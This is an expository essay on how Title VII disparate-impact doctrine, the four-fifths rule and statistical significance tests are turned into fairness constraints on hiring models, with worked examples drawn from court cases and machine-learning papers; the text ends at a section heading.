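# Turning Anti-Discrimination Law into Statistical Constraints on Learned Models

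## The legal inquiry and the learned model

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers in the United States to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It applies whether a manager or a computer program sorts the applications. Surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) put the share of US employers that use AI tools in hiring above 80 per cent. Many of these tools rely on a learned model, which is a rule for scoring or choosing people that an algorithm has fitted to past data. For more than a decade, computer scientists have tried to build parts of anti-discrimination law into such models as fairness constraints, which are numerical conditions on group outcomes that a model must meet during fitting or before release. The law they draw on developed through disputes over diplomas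 and paper tests, and judges and legislators did not write it to be expressed as an optimisation problem.

### Treatment and impact

Lawyers separate two forms of discrimination. Take a delivery company that is hiring dispatchers. If a manager sets women's applications aside because he expects women to leave and have children, the company has committed disparate treatment: it has treated people differently because of a protected trait. Now imagine that the manager does nothing of the kind, and the company simply rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. The rule reads the same for everybody and nobody meant any harm by it. But women more often leave work to care for children, so the rule removes more of them. That is disparate impact, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. (Had the company picked the rule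 in order to keep women out, it would be back to disparate treatment. Neutral wording does not cure a discriminatory purpose.)

The example resembles a real case. Workday, which sells human resources software, is the defendant in a proposed class action that job applicants filed in 2023. Among other things, they allege that its tools screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in an employment history. Workday denies the claims and told reporters that its technology looks only at job qualifications. An employer might call a gap in employment a job qualification, and much of the law of disparate impact concerns how the employer would have to prove it.

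### Griggs v. Duke Power

The text of Title VII now covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, as stated in the summary of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a Supreme Court case about promotion exams for firefighters. Disparate impact entered the statute by way of an earlier Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971).

Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high school diploma. It set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have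 failed. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose in these requirements, and the Court of Appeals treated that finding as decisive.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act also reaches "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that "the touchstone is business necessity". Duke Power had not shown that its requirements were necessary. It had adopted them without studying whether they were related to job performance, and a vice president testified only that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. Employees who had never met the requirements continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. The Court added that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, but had required the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

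The evidence of impact was rough by later standards. A footnote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, gives 1960 census figures for North Carolina, where 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school. It also cites a finding in another case by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, that 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a battery that included the two tests Duke Power used. Neither pair of figures describes the people who applied to Duke Power. The justices did not calculate what chance alone might have produced, but the gaps were so large that they hardly needed to. Most of the statistical difficulty in this field arises when the gap is smaller or the applicants are few.

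### The three steps

*Griggs* left it unclear how much an employer had to prove. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the plaintiff then had to persuade the court it was inadequate. The Court also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, because an imbalanced workforce can have many innocent causes. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the holding that plaintiffs bore the burden of persuasion on business justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes the resulting provisions in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). A case that reaches trial has three steps.

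1. **Impact.** The plaintiff must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. This first showing is the prima facie case. It does not establish discrimination; it obliges the employer to justify the practice.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither phrase.
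3. **Alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that another practice would have less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Courts also expect the alternative to serve the employer's needs.

At the delivery company, the rejected women would first have to show that the gap rule, and not something else in the hiring process, disproportionately screened out women. The company might answer with records showing that dispatchers who had been out of work made more mistakes. The women could then propose replacing the rule with a short dispatching exercise. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* reports that in practice few plaintiffs win at that last stage. It also points out that a prima facie case is expensive even for an employer that goes on to win, which gives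 employers a strong incentive to avoid one. That incentive explains much of the interest in models that pass statistical tests.

Federal agencies turned against disparate impact in 2025 and 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel advised that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review. The statute remains in force, and private suits continue. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the suit against Workday to proceed.

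### From features to a cutoff

A hiring model computes a numerical score from facts about an applicant, called features, such as years of experience, skills on a résumé, answers to a questionnaire, and months out of work. To fit a model, the delivery company would collect the features of past dispatchers and an outcome for each, such as whether a supervisor rated that person satisfactory after a year. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. Given a new applicant's features $x$, the model computes a score $s(x)$, often an estimate of the probability that the person will do well. The company chooses a cutoff $c$ and advances everyone with $s(x) \ge c$.

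The algorithm can penalize employment gaps even if nobody adopts a rule about them. If dispatchers with gaps got worse ratings in the past, for whatever reason, the algorithm will tend to give gaps a negative weight, and something close to the old rule becomes part of the score. If supervisors rated women unfairly low, the model will reproduce some of that too, because the ratings are its only measure of a good dispatcher.

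Two quantities describe the result. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are chosen or pass. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. In symbols, for a group $g$,

$$SR_g = \frac{\text{applicants selected from } g}{\text{applicants from } g}, \qquad IR_g = \frac{SR_g}{\max_k SR_k}.$$

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model passes 120 men and 108 women, which gives selection rates of 60 and 54 per cent and an impact ratio for women of 0.90. At a cutoff of 0.8, it passes 30 men and 18 women, and the ratio falls to 0.60. The model and the applicants are the same in both cases. A model's impact ratio therefore means little without the cutoff, which the employer often sets after the developer has finished the model.

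### Chance and error

Even a hiring process that ignored sex would rarely select men and women at exactly equal rates, so a plaintiff who finds a gap has to address the possibility that it arose by chance. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that sex has no bearing on who gets selected. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the employer did not discriminate.

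Raghavan and Kim describe two firms that each select 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. The larger firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the smaller one hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The smaller firm's p-value is 1, because five hires cannot be split evenly between men and women, and every possible outcome has a gap at least as large as three to two. The larger firm's p-value is about 0.14, which is the chance that picking 50 of the 200 applicants at random would give a split of 30 to 20 or a more uneven one, in either direction.

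Courts conventionally look for a p-value below 10, 5 or 1 per cent before they call a gap statistically significant. Raghavan and Kim rightly say the disparity is clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but it would still fail all three cutoffs there. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the p-value drops below one in a million.

A confidence interval presents the same uncertainty as a range. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of many repeated samples. For the firm with 100 applicants of each sex, the usual approximation gives an interval for the gap in selection rates that runs from about 2 percentage points in women's favour to 22 points in men's. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 6 to 14 points in men's favour. The first interval is more informative than the result "not significant". It includes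 zero, so the firm may select men and women at the same rate, but it also includes a gap of 20 points, which most people would consider serious. Failing to find a disparity in data like these is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

Such a test can produce a false positive (a type I error), finding a disparity where there was only chance, or a false negative (a type II error), missing a disparity that is real. A false positive makes an employer pay to defend a harmless practice, while a false negative leaves the applicants who lost out without a case. The 5 per cent cutoff limits false positives to about one in twenty of the cases where the null hypothesis is true, but it places no limit on false negatives. If a firm's practice selects men at 30 per cent and women at 20 per cent, a test on 100 applicants of each sex will miss the difference more often than not. A stricter cutoff would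 miss it even more often. With the practice and the test fixed, only more data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### A constraint on learning

In the usual way of fitting a model, the algorithm looks for the weights, written $\theta$, that produce the fewest errors on past data. A fairness constraint adds a condition that the winning model must also satisfy. One common version is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[h_\theta(x_i) \neq y_i\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|SR_A(\theta) - SR_B(\theta)\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

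Here $x_i$ holds the features of the $i$-th of $n$ past cases, $y_i$ is that person's outcome (1 for satisfactory, 0 for not), and $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's decision at a fixed cutoff. The bracketed term equals 1 when the decision and the outcome disagree and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by $n$ is the error rate. $SR_A(\theta)$ and $SR_B(\theta)$ are the model's selection rates for groups A and B, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between them that the developer allows. The condition has no effect when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and requires equal rates when $\varepsilon$ is 0.

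Suppose the algorithm can choose among only three models. The first errs on 10 per cent of past cases and has a gap of 14 points between the groups, the second errs on 11 per cent with a gap of 6 points, and the third errs on 13 per cent with a gap of 1 point. With no constraint, the algorithm returns the first model. With a tolerance of 8 points it returns the second, and with a tolerance of 5 points it returns the third. Real algorithms search over a vast number of models, but they involve the same trade-off between error and the gap.

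Raghavan and Kim report that many developers, rather than writing the condition into the search, fit a model in the ordinary way, run statistical tests on its selection rates, remove the features that contribute most to any significant difference, and refit it until it passes. Either way, Raghavan and Kim argue, developers use the statistic beforehand as a target, whereas a court uses it to decide whether an employer must explain a practice that has already affected people.

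The selection rates in the formula are also calculated from a sample. A model can satisfy the condition exactly on 200 past applicants and violate it on the next 200 by chance, just as the gap at a small firm may be luck. Some methods therefore add a confidence guarantee, a bound on the probability that the procedure returns a model that violates the constraint. To certify a model this way, a developer must start by presuming that there is a disparity and find enough evidence against it, whereas a plaintiff's test presumes that there is none.

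The formula captures the legal inquiry only in part. The limit on the gap resembles impact, the error rate resembles business necessity, and the search over $\theta$ resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative. But the error rate is only as job related as the supervisors' ratings it is based on, and the statute doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$. Which of the three steps can a developer write as a condition on data, and how certain can anyone be that a model meets it?

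## The four-fifths rule as a constraint

Title VII sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups' selection rates. Many developers who needed a number took it from the four-fifths rule in Section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. The rule's drafters meant it as a guide for investigators.

### A rule of thumb for four agencies

In the years after 1964, several federal agencies enforced employment discrimination law, and they issued differing guidance on pre-employment tests. Raghavan and Kim recount how the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted the Uniform Guidelines to settle on one position. The agencies would treat a practice with an adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a group, as discriminatory unless the employer justified it. The Guidelines explained at length how to justify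 a practice through validation, which means producing evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts job performance. An employer whose test had no adverse impact did not have to validate it. Validation was technical and costly, so employers had a lot of money at stake in where the agencies set the threshold for adverse impact.

The agencies drew the line with a ratio. Under section 4D, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, and they generally do not if it is higher. Written as a constraint, the rule is

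$$SR_g \;\ge\; 0.8 \,\max_k SR_k \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

If 60 per cent of men pass the delivery company's screen, at least 48 per cent of women must pass too.

The formula leaves out the word "generally" and the exceptions that section 4D goes on to list. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if the employer's special recruiting efforts have changed the mix of applicants. An algorithm that enforces the inequality uses only the selection rates, so it can't take these circumstances into account as an investigator can.

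The agencies wanted a "practical device" to direct their attention to "serious discrepancies" in hiring and promotion. A ratio suited that purpose because an investigator could calculate it from two headcounts for each group. The agencies stated in the Guidelines that the rule was not meant to resolve individual complaints, and courts have since declined to treat it as decisive. From the start, scholars and advocates on all sides criticised its use for identifying discrimination.

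The Guidelines are losing official support. In June 2026, an Office of Legal Counsel opinion objected that they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then deleted references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis, which reported the change in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. But the government has extended the EEOC's authority to require records of applicants' race, ethnicity and sex until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), so employers will still have the figures needed to calculate the ratio.

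### From evidence to definition

The rule entered computer science mainly through Feldman, Friedler and colleagues' *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that disparate impact is not in itself illegal. But by their definition, a data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's selection rate is at most 80% of the majority's. They concede in a footnote that this definition ignores statistical significance.

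Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how far this definition departs from the regulation. Agencies generally regarded a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of disparate impact, but the new definition equates the two. It also extends an employment rule to any yes-or-no decision and replaces a list of racial, ethnic and sex groups with a single trait that has two values. Section 4D compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, whereas Feldman and colleagues compare the minority with the majority. If an employer selects 40 per cent of a white majority and 60 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio under the new definition is 1.5, which does not count as disparate impact. Under section 4D, the ratio for white applicants is 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

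Feldman and colleagues also connected the ratio to a guessing problem. Suppose that someone sees the features of each applicant to the delivery company and has to guess the applicant's sex. The balanced error rate is the average of two shares: the share of men whom the guesser takes for women and the share of women whom the guesser takes for men. Tossing a coin gives a balanced error rate of one half. A hiring model can also serve as a guesser, if we read every selection as "man" and every rejection as "woman". Let $\beta$ be the share of women the model selects and $SR_M$ the share of men. The guesser is wrong about the men the model rejects and the women it selects, so

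$$BER = \frac{(1 - SR_M) + \beta}{2}.$$

If the model fails the four-fifths rule, then $SR_M$ is at least $1.25\beta$, and substituting that value gives

$$BER \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

So if any model using the features has a low ratio, those features must reveal something about applicants' sex. Feldman and colleagues therefore fit the best classifier they can to predict sex from the features. If its balanced error rate is above $1/2 - \beta/8$, they certify that no model using those features can have disparate impact. They tested the method on three data sets, including the exam results of 118 firefighters from the *Ricci* case. None of the data they certified showed disparate impact under any of three standard types of model.

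The certificate and the four-fifths rule can disagree because the balanced error rate depends on the difference between the two selection rates, whereas the rule depends on their quotient. Suppose that 40 per cent of women were selected in the past, which puts the threshold at 0.45, and that the best guesser has a balanced error rate of 0.46, so the data pass. An error rate of 0.46 rules out any gap above 8 percentage points. A model that selects 48 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women has an 8-point gap and an acceptable ratio of 0.83, but a stricter model that selects 12 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women has the same gap and a ratio of 0.33. The certificate therefore covers only models that select women at least as often as the $\beta$ in the calculation. Feldman and colleagues recognise that it becomes empty as $\beta$ approaches zero and warn that a company could exploit this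 by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" proposes a repair for data that fail its test, giving people of equal rank within their own groups the same value. In its invented example, women average 550 on an exam and men average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally within their groups, so both receive a repaired score of 625. After a full repair, the score no longer helps predict an applicant's sex, and any cutoff selects men and women at the same rate. The four-fifths rule requires far less than this, so the paper also offers partial repairs that reduce accuracy less. An employer would have to know an applicant's sex to repair the score, which brings back the problem of disparate treatment.

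### Substitutes that an algorithm can follow

In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) wanted a condition they could enforce during fitting, and they found the ratio badly suited to this. An algorithm typically fits a model through many small adjustments to the weights. If an adjustment moves nobody across the cutoff, the ratio stays the same and gives the algorithm no direction for the next adjustment. The ratio is also non-convex as a function of the weights, which means roughly that a search can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby but far from the best overall.

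They replaced the ratio with a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)\, d_\theta(x_i)\right| \le c .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ is a man and 0 if she is a woman, $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the applicant's signed distance from the boundary between selection and rejection, positive on the selected side. The developer chooses the limit $c$. For the families of models that Zafar and colleagues study, the condition is convex and easy to enforce. They tested it on income data for about 45,000 people and marketing data for about 41,000 bank customers. As they lowered $c$, the ratio rose, and it reached 1 when the covariance reached zero. They note that they observed this relationship but did not derive it.

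The relationship can fail because covariance depends on average distance, while the four-fifths rule depends on how many people in each group are selected. For example, if five men have distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and five women have distances of −1, −1, −1, −1 and 4, both groups average zero. The covariance is therefore zero, and the model satisfies the strictest possible limit. But it selects four of the men and one of the women, for a ratio of 0.25.

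Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, went back to counting people, but they blurred the count. An exact count gives an applicant 1 for being above the cutoff and 0 for being below it. They replace that jump with a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that somebody right at the cutoff counts as half a selection and somebody far above it counts as nearly a whole one. If $\widetilde{SR}_A$ and $\widetilde{SR}_B$ are the blurred selection rates of two groups, the condition is

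$$0.8\,\widetilde{SR}_A \le \widetilde{SR}_B \quad \text{and} \quad 0.8\,\widetilde{SR}_B \le \widetilde{SR}_A .$$

This is the four-fifths rule with approximate rates, and the algorithm can measure the effect of a small adjustment to the weights. Khatti and colleagues also state that if every applicant's blurred value lies within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, the true gap in selection rates can exceed the blurred gap by at most $\gamma$. Covariance has no comparable bound, because distances can be arbitrarily large.

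The quality of the approximation depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose a model's scores run from 0 to 1 with a cutoff of 0.5, and the developer applies the sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, to the score minus the cutoff. The most confident selection then counts as only 0.62, and the most confident rejection as 0.38. If the model confidently selects 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and confidently rejects everyone else, its true ratio is 0.50 but its blurred ratio is 0.86, so it passes the four-fifths test.

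In experiments on income data and law school data, Khatti and colleagues found that the plain sigmoid left models well short of the target ratio. When they multiplied the distances by 50, which makes the curve almost vertical, the ratios were very close to the target. With a required ratio of 0.8, accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the law school data, where models needed little change to meet it, and 81.4 per cent on the income data, where unconstrained models had ratios of only 0.3 to 0.4. So developers can now impose the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule quite precisely, at least on the data they have, but the constraint still omits the exceptions in section 4D.

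### The rule in software

Most developers encounter the rule as a default setting. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven toolkits for measuring fairness in February 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80 per cent. Audit-AI, from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", but it has never been a legal requirement. Aequitas treated any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, even for quantities such as false positive rates, to which the Guidelines do not apply the rule. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending, and two of the commercial products were aimed at finance.

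The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which called the quantity a "selection rate ratio" and recommended no threshold. Watkins and colleagues came across a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80 per cent from IBM's toolkit.

They put total downloads at more than 600,000 and worry about how many unfounded legal claims could result. That total somewhat overstates the problem, because Fairlearn accounts for more than half of it and a download does not show that anybody relied on the threshold. The survey is better evidence of what developers were told than of what they did.

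### Selectivity, cutoffs and rankings

Because the rule divides one selection rate by another, the gap it permits depends on the highest group's rate. Another group can trail by 18 percentage points and pass if the highest rate is 90 per cent, but by only 0.4 of a point if the highest rate is 2 per cent.

Raghavan and Kim describe two employers. The first hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants, and fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75. The second hires 90 per cent of white applicants and 73 per cent of Black applicants, and passes with a ratio of 0.81. Out of every thousand Black applicants, the first employer hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. The second employer also rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants, while the first rejects both groups at almost the same rate.

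The ratio still has some merit, because a white applicant's chance of being hired at the selective employer is a third higher than a Black applicant's, and that may matter a great deal when the job is scarce and valuable. Raghavan and Kim say only that nobody can judge which employer poses the greater threat to equal opportunity without knowing more about the job and the procedure, and that it is far from obvious that the selective one does. Anyone who fixes a constraint at 0.8 makes that judgment in advance for every job.

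A scoring model can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the cutoff. The table extends the earlier example of 200 men and 200 women who apply to the delivery company and varies only the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Gap in rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 174 | 3 points | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 108 | 6 points | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 75 | 7.5 points | 0.83 |
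| 0.7 | 60 | 45 | 7.5 points | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 6 points | 0.60 |

The model passes the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 0.6 and fails at 0.7. The covariance measure from Zafar and colleagues is the same in every row, because moving the cutoff changes everyone's distance from it by the same amount. Therefore, no single limit on covariance can correspond to a ratio of 0.8.

An employer can take advantage of this. Suppose it has time to interview 48 people. It could set the official cutoff at 0.5, report a ratio of 0.90, and then interview from the top of the list down. It would interview the 30 men and 18 women who score above 0.8. Raghavan and Kim warn about this kind of screening, in which an early stage passes the test and the unequal ranking affects who is selected later.

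A ranking may have no cutoff. Suppose five men and five women are ranked in the order man, woman, man, man, woman, man, woman, man, woman, woman. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1 for the top two, 0.33 for the top four, 0.67 for the top five and 0.75 for the top seven. An employer who makes offers in order until somebody accepts does not know how far down the list it will go, so the developer cannot know which of these ratios to constrain. If a recruiter treats the score as one consideration among several, nobody is selected by a cutoff alone, so the ratio at any cutoff does not describe the actual decisions.

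### Triggers and targets

The main objection to the constraint builds on Raghavan and Kim's contrast between treating the four-fifths rule as a developer's target and treating it as a court's reason to ask questions. Better arithmetic would not answer this objection, which has four steps.

1. In law, a low ratio prompts an inquiry.
2. A constraint makes the ratio a target.
3. The ratio depends only on whom the model selects and which groups they belong to. The legal inquiry also takes in the size of the pool, the validity of the procedure and the available alternatives.
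4. A model can therefore meet the target and still be unlawful.

The conclusion is right, and a simple example shows it. Suppose a national delivery company screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and passes 50 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women. The ratio is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold. Yet chance would almost never produce a gap that wide in so large a pool, and 800 fewer women passed than would have at the men's rate. Section 4D's exceptions allow for such a case, and the women could sue. If the company relied on the ratio and never checked whether its scores predicted good dispatching, it would have little defence.

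That example shows only that 0.8 is the wrong threshold for a large employer, and a developer could respond by adding a test of statistical significance to the constraint. The second step raises a harder problem, because an algorithm will meet a target in whatever way loses the least accuracy. On the bank data, the constrained models of Zafar and colleagues improved their ratios only by rejecting people outside the protected group whom the ordinary model accepted, so nobody in the protected group gained anything. An employer that selects 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women could likewise reach 0.8 by cutting the men's rate to 50 per cent.

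The ratio also does not depend on whether the model is any good. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that chose people at random would pass any test of this kind. Henry Chambers, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks designers who concentrate on the ratio may neglect validity. They could end up with a tool that passes the test but still discriminates and does not help the employer choose better people.

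The distinction between a trigger and a target is less sharp than argued above, though. From 1978, the Guidelines excused employers from validating a test that had no adverse impact, which gave them a reason to aim for a ratio of 0.8. Industrial psychologists have long checked the ratio while designing tests. Raghavan and Kim accept this, and say the difference is in who makes the trade-off between validity and adverse impact. A psychologist considers both when comparing several tests, and can reject one that relies too heavily on where candidates went to college. An algorithm takes into account only what the developer wrote into it, and the developer may never see the models it rejected.

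The best defence of the constraint is that even a crude target makes firms look for models with smaller gaps between groups. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different gaps. A developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the model with the smaller gap and may never find out that it exists. Another advantage of the ratio is that, unlike measures of accuracy, it does not rely on past outcomes. If supervisors underrated women, a model that reproduces their ratings will look accurate, but its ratio will still be low and someone will have to explain why.

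This defence is persuasive but limited, and it is consistent with the conclusion that a model can pass and still be unlawful. The constraint gives the algorithm no reason to raise the ratio above 0.8. Given one model with a ratio of 0.81 and another with a ratio of 0.95 that makes one more error in a thousand cases, the constrained algorithm will return the first. To get the second, the developer would have to reverse the problem and minimise the gap between groups within a fixed loss of accuracy.

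## Statistical and practical significance in court

The four-fifths rule gives the same result for ten applicants as for ten thousand if the selection rates are the same. Judges have usually also asked whether chance could plausibly explain the gap in rates. A developer can turn that question into a constraint too, but must first decide several details that courts have left open or settled in conflicting ways.

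The four-fifths rule and the usual test of statistical significance can give opposite results. If a local delivery company selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.67. If a national company selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,850 of 10,000 women, its ratio is 0.95. The local company fails the four-fifths rule and the national company passes, but only the national company's difference in selection rates is statistically significant.

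### Two or three standard deviations

The formula that courts quote most often comes from a case about grand jury selection. A grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary, and he argued that officials had kept other Mexican-Americans off grand juries there. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population. If officials had drawn names at random, about 688 of the 870 people they summoned over 11 years would have been Mexican-American, but only 339 were.

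In a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court measured that shortfall in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how far a random result typically falls from the expected one. For $n$ independent draws, each with probability $p$ of picking a member of the group, it is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12 .$$

The shortfall of 349 people was therefore about 29 standard deviations, and the Court put the odds of such an extreme result at less than 1 in $10^{140}$. It then gave a general rule that, for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random. The Court repeated the rule the same year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, an employment case.

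A threshold of "two or three" standard deviations is imprecise. If only chance is at work, a large sample will fall more than two standard deviations from the expected value about once in 22 times, and more than three about once in 370 times. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Boston and the surrounding region, noted in a footnote that any number greater than two or three is greater than two. It said that most federal courts have settled on 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 5 per cent.

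*Castaneda* compared one group with its known share of a population. An employer's applicants form two groups, and chance affects the selection rate of each. The two-sample z-test allows for both:

$$z = \frac{SR_M - SR_W}{\sqrt{\overline{SR}\,(1-\overline{SR})\left(\frac{1}{n_M}+\frac{1}{n_W}\right)}} .$$

Here $n_M$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of men and women who applied, and $\overline{SR}$ is the overall selection rate. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap under the null hypothesis that sex makes no difference, so $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the observed gap and zero.

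The local company selects 25 per cent of all its applicants, which makes the denominator of $z$ 6.1 percentage points. Its gap is 10 points, so $z$ is about 1.63 and the p-value is 0.10. The national company's denominator is 0.64 points and its gap is 1.5 points, so $z$ is about 2.33 and the p-value is 0.02. Only the national company's gap is statistically significant at a threshold of 1.96, and neither gap is significant at a threshold of three.

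The z-test assumes that chance results follow the bell-shaped normal curve, which is only approximately true of counts and can be badly wrong when very few people pass or very few fail. Fisher's exact test avoids this assumption by working from the possible ways to divide the 50 selections between men and women. It gives a p-value of 0.14 for both the local company and Raghavan and Kim's larger firm, whose figures were identical. Statisticians commonly use the exact test when the expected number in any category, such as women selected, is below about five.

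The choice of test can decide a close case. If the local company had selected 33 men instead of 30, the z-test would give a p-value of 0.037 and the exact test one just above 0.05. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* (2017) includes an example of the opposite disagreement, in which an employer drug-tests 45 white and 55 Black applicants. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.049, while the chi-square test, which is equivalent to the z-test for two groups, gives 0.079.

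### One tail or two

The leading decision on how many standard deviations correspond to the 5 per cent level is the D.C. Circuit's *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987). Women in the US Foreign Service claimed, among other things, that the State Department promoted women from one salary class to the next at a lower rate than men. The gap was 1.88 standard deviations by their figures and 1.76 by the department's. The trial judge adopted the 5 per cent level and equated it with 1.65 standard deviations, although an earlier D.C. Circuit decision had equated it with about two.

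Both conversions are correct. A two-tailed test measures how often chance would produce a gap this large in either direction, whereas a one-tailed test counts only gaps that disadvantage women. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, the one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed one. The 5 per cent cutoff is therefore 1.65 standard deviations with one tail and 1.96 with two, and the promotion figures fell between these cutoffs.

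The argument for a one-tailed test is that nobody in such a suit alleges that the employer favoured women. Baldus and Cole, whose treatise on statistical proof the D.C. Circuit consulted, used two-tailed tests throughout their 1980 edition, but by 1986 they preferred to allow one-tailed tests where other evidence ruled out a bias in favour of the plaintiffs' group. The court nevertheless chose two-tailed tests as the general rule. It reasoned that the hypothesis being tested is that the employer treated men and women equally, in which case a gap of a given size would be as likely to favour women as men. Some plaintiffs also objected to being assigned too often to consular work, which other women might have sued to obtain.

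The argument about symmetry matters less than it seems to, because counting one tail or two does not change the evidence. A two-tailed test at 5 per cent is the same as a one-tailed test at 2.5 per cent. The judges acknowledged this in a footnote, reading the Supreme Court's language as requiring at least 1.96 standard deviations under either label. In effect, they chose a stricter threshold. That choice has support in the statistics chapter of a reference manual for judges, where Kaye and Freedman call one-tailed tests at 5 per cent "weak evidence" (quoted in Schachtman Law's *Pin the Tail on the Significance Test*, 2012).

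*Palmer* did not rule out one-tailed tests altogether. It also allowed plaintiffs to combine a gap between 1.65 and 1.96 standard deviations with other evidence of discrimination. The local delivery company is close to the edge of that range, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.051. If it had selected one more man, its gap would have been significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed test.

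### A gap of one percentage point

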